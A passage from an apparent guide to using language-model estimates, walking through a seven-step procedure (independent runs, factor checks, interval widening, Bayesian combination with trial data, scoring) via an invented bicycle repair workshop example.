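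An editable program lets users correct one factor, test how much each one matters and find where two people disagree, though users may not do any of this. No published trial seems to have compared giving people a program with giving them only a number. In the bean trial, showing people the working did not by itself improve their choices.

### A procedure, with an example

Lena, an invented organizer, is opening a free bicycle repair workshop in a town of 50,000 people. To order parts, she needs to know how many repairs the workshop will do in its first year.

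1. **Fix the units and the rule for settling the answer.** Units mistakes were costly for bots on Metaculus. Lena asks how many repairs the workshop will log from 1 January to 31 December 2027, as a whole number, counting a bicycle again if it comes back.

2. **Write your own estimate first.** Both the bean guessers and the pathology experts did this and still moved towards bad advice, so it doesn't prevent anchoring. It does preserve an independent estimate to compare with the model's. Lena writes 1,500, with a 90% interval of 500 to 4,500. She keeps these numbers out of her prompt, because models anchor too, and she doesn't ask the model to confirm them. The people who used AI to check a guess did worst in Ming's pilot.

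3. **Ask for several independent estimates with the factors shown.** Lena asks in five new conversations and gets 2,400, 2,700, 3,000, 3,600 and 12,000. The median answer multiplies 50,000 residents by 0.6 bicycles each and assumes that people bring in 10% of the bicycles. Its 90% interval is 1,500 to 6,000. Taking the median limits the damage from the 12,000 but can't remove an error that all five share. Asking one model to play several experts may not help much either. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), simulated experts disagreed less than human ones, possibly because their views were less diverse.

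4. **Check the factors that matter most.** The largest error dominates a product. Lena knows the population and doubts that 0.6 is far off, but 10% could easily be 3% or 30%. A similar workshop in a town of 30,000 logged 1,080 repairs in its first year. At 0.6 bicycles per person, that is 6%. With this figure, the estimate falls to 1,800.

5. **Widen the interval by a measured amount.** The median run's interval extended a factor of 2 each way, which would now give 900 to 3,600. The 90% intervals of several leading models contained about 75% of the answers in QuantSightBench, so Lena applies the simple widening rule. The factor of 2 becomes 2.7, and the interval becomes about 670 to 4,850. With a hundred past questions of her own, she could use conformal adjustment, which Hobor and colleagues found effective even for severely overconfident intervals.

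6. **Add real data, even a few points.** In OpenEstimate, adding a model's estimate to five records usually beat the records alone. Lena holds four trial days and repairs 9, 17, 10 and 16 bicycles, an average of 13. With 100 opening days planned, that suggests 1,300 repairs. Four summer days may not represent a whole year, so she allows a standard deviation of 0.40 in natural logarithms, compared with 0.60 for the model-based estimate. Bayes' rule then gives the trial days 69% of the weight. The combined estimate is about 1,440, with a 90% interval of 830 to 2,480.

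7. **Record everything and score it.** Lena saves the prompts, the factors and all three forecasts before the workshop opens.

Suppose the workshop logs 1,200 repairs. In base-10 logarithms, the scores are as follows, with lower values better in both columns.

| Forecast | 90% interval | Log error | Interval score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lena's own: 1,500 | 500 to 4,500 | 0.10 | 0.95 |
| Model's median answer: 3,000 | 1,500 to 6,000 | 0.40 | 2.54 |
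| Final: 1,440 | 830 to 2,480 | 0.08 | 0.48 |

Lena's first guess was nearly as close as the final estimate, but its interval was twice as wide on the logarithmic scale. One outcome can't show which method is better, and if there had been 2,000 repairs, her first guess would have been closer. After a few dozen such questions, she can start to see whether her checks improve on the model's answers. After about a hundred, she can replace the 75% coverage from QuantSightBench with the coverage she has measured.
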